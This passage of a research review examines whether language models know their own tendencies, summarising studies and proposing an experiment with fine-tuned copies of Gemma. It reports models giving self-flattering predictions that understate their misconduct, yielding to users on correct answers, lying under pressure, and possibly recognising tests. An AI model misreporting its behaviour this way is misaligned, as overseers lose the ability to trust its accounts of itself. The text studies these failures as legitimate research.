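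A model's advantage in describing itself may also shrink as an outside observer sees more examples. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Llama and Qwen learned to describe features inside Llama (patterns of activation that stand for particular concepts). With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71–89% of its final scores, compared with 24–66% for Qwen. A shrinking advantage would make privileged access harder to find after choice fine-tuning, where a few examples can reveal the pattern.

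### Descriptions of AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar ran the broadest test of whether models' self-descriptions are about themselves. They studied twelve models, counting three frontier models twice because they tested each with and without reasoning. Their nine evaluations covered behavior such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules.

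One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct exam answer when a user objected. The researchers calculated this rate for each exam subject and asked the model to predict it. They then correlated predicted and actual rates across subjects, so a model scored well if it knew where it gave in more often, even if its predictions were all too low. Averaged over models and evaluations, the correlations were:

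| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the exact questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
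| The other models' average behavior | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself rather than asking a generic question made no clear difference, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Each model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with the behavior of the other models.

A null result is weak evidence against self-knowledge when all models behave alike, because a model then has no distinctive behavior to know about. The researchers estimated that only about 4% of the measurable variation in exam accuracy was specific to individual models. The figure was about 97% on a test in which users pressed an airline agent to break company policy, yet self-descriptions did no better there. However, that test was less fair in another way, since the model saw only the start of a long interaction and had to predict the rest.

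Asking models about themselves did make their answers more flattering. Where a high rate of a behavior was harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they could see the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. Making the misconduct more obvious could lead models to deny it more strongly. One evaluation offered extra points for answers the model believed were wrong. When the description stated this openly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%.

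Frontier models did not describe themselves detectably better than smaller ones, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. The researchers also could not tell whether some models behaved well because they recognized the tests.

In a preliminary analysis, the researchers showed each model the exact exam questions and asked how a particular named model would do. The predictions correlated at 0.28 with the accuracy of the model making them, but at only 0.21 with the named model's accuracy. Reading the questions probably led the model to work out its own answers, which then influenced its predictions about any model. So although the result looked like self-knowledge at first, the model was using a kind of private information without treating it as information about itself.

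Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether the ability that Binder and colleagues trained extends to general tendencies. Similar training raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy about single responses from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a single response takes shape in one computation, which the model can learn to report, whereas a rate across many situations isn't present in any one computation. They haven't examined the models' activations to check this.

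### How far this applies to trained risk-seeking

The researchers had not trained these tendencies into the models for the test. Choice fine-tuning, by contrast, pushes a model in one direction, often hard enough to change nearly every choice. A generic picture of AI assistants can't explain why the risky and safe copies of Gemma 3 describe themselves differently, because it would lead both copies to give the same answer.

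The two kinds of study also test different knowledge. A risk-trained model has to say which way it leans overall, while the models in *Strangers to Themselves* had to say in which situations a tendency was stronger. A model might correctly call itself risk-seeking without knowing whether it takes more risks with money or with health. Nobody has tested a risk-trained model on that, but the low correlations suggest it would do badly.

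The hypothesis about single computations may not apply to Gemma either. Its adapter added nearly the same vector to every text, so the cause of its boldness was present even when it answered a question about itself. A trained disposition like this could be easier to report than a natural one whose causes vary with the situation.

A chat model may also tend to call itself cautious because that sounds better, which would make a safe copy look self-aware and a risky copy look ignorant. Comparing the two copies mostly removes this problem, because the same bias should affect both.

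### What an outsider can read in the training data

In the risk experiments, the risky option is the right answer to every training question, so an outsider with the training data can easily tell which option the model was trained to prefer. A chooser with no preference would take the risky option 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, and the Gemma 3 training set had about 230 questions. The model can at best identify the direction of its preference as well as someone who has read a page of those questions and answers.

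The purchase experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is harder for an outside observer, who could not guess a character's five weights from a glance at the choices but could estimate them by running a regression on the training data. The researchers used regression to measure the model's actual weights from 50 new purchases per character, and the training data held just as many choices for each.

An outsider who recovered the intended weights perfectly and reported them as the model's own would score 0.84, because the intended weights correlated with GPT-4o's actual weights at 0.84. GPT-4o's own reports scored 0.54, or 0.74 after training on accurate reports. Real estimates from 50 choices would contain errors, but the outsider would still score higher than the reports GPT-4o gave before that training, unless the estimates correlated with the intended weights at less than about 0.54/0.84 =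 0.64.

The same comparison favors an outside observer in the Qwen3-32B model that Atkinson and colleagues trained. Even at the later checkpoint, the weights behind the model's choices correlated at 0.92 with the intended weights but at only 0.83 with the model's own reports.

A model could do worse than the outsider in this comparison and still know where its actual weights differ from the intended ones, which the outsider doesn't. The correlation between its reports and the intended weights would help test this. If GPT-4o's reports are its actual weights plus random error, that correlation should be about 0.54 × 0.84 = 0.45. If they are the intended weights plus random error, it should be about 0.64. The estimates of the actual weights would have to be precise, because errors in them would also push the correlation toward 0.64 and hide self-knowledge.

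Models that have only partly learned a behavior offer another way to test whether self-reports reflect the model or just its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński use the term "dataset echo" for a self-report that repeats what a model saw in training, whether or not it learned the behavior. Early saved versions of their French-switching model, which had barely learned the behavior, seldom reported it. This is evidence against an echo, because an outsider who had only the training data would have said that every version had the behavior. However, an outsider who also knew how long each version had trained might have predicted the same pattern.

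Even a simple classifier can serve as the outside observer. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which a model sees examples labeled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. A classifier that received only the model's initial representation of the input words, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model or better, although correct labeling had seemed to require access to the activations that determined the labels.

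### The missing experiment

No published experiment on risk or patience compares a model trained on choices with an equally informed observer. A good experiment would need to test a disposition that the training data does not fully reveal.

Researchers could fine-tune 20 copies of one model on the same gambles about money, changing only the adapter's random starting values and the order of the examples. They could then measure each copy's choices in areas the training never covered, such as health, friendships, very large stakes and waiting for rewards. One copy might be bold about health and another cautious. Since all the copies were trained on the same data, nobody could tell from the data which copy was bold and which was cautious.

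Next, they would ask each copy how it would choose in each area, and compare its reports with the choices of every copy:

self-advantage = average r(reports of A, choices of A) − average r(reports of A, choices of B)

where A and B are different copies. The copies would be near-twins, which meets the objection about similarity. If they turned out to behave identically, the experiment would show nothing, so the researchers would first have to measure the choices twice and check that the differences between copies were stable.

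Several comparisons would help to explain any advantage:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The original model reads the training choices in its prompt and describes a copy trained on them | The data alone reveals the answer |
| Another copy trains on the same choices, labeled as those of a named person | The model has learned a fact about the choices, with or without the disposition |
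| A risk-trained copy hears, falsely, that it learned from safe choices | The report follows what the prompt claims about the model |
| A risk-trained copy describes a typical AI, an accountant and another copy | Training has changed how the model talks about risk in general |

The original model, without the fine-tuning, is the most direct outside observer because it has the same knowledge and abilities the fine-tuned copies started with. If it predicted the copies' choices in every area as well as they did, there would be no sign that they have privileged access to themselves. Researchers should also vary how many of those choices the original is shown, in case the copies have an advantage only when it has few examples.

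In tests with injected concepts, questions about another model have helped distinguish introspection from a general readiness to say yes. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether it detected an injected thought in itself, and separately whether another model had one. When they injected the concept at certain layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself. At other layers, it said yes more often about itself, so they concluded that it could detect injections. But when it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about 75% of the time.

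The false label would need the most care. A copy that calls itself cautious after being told that it learned from safe choices might be relying on the experimenter's statement more than on its own tendencies, as a person might. The researchers should also check whether the label changes the copy's choices. If it kept gambling but began to call itself cautious, its self-description would depend more on what it had been told than on how it behaves.

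Even a clear self-advantage could come from simulation: each copy might imagine a choice about health and report the result. To test this, researchers could ask some questions about a single choice and others about the outcome of a long series of choices, which a model can't easily work through before answering. Simulation should help much more with the single choice. If the advantage were equally large for the long series, the copies would probably be using stored information about their own tendencies.
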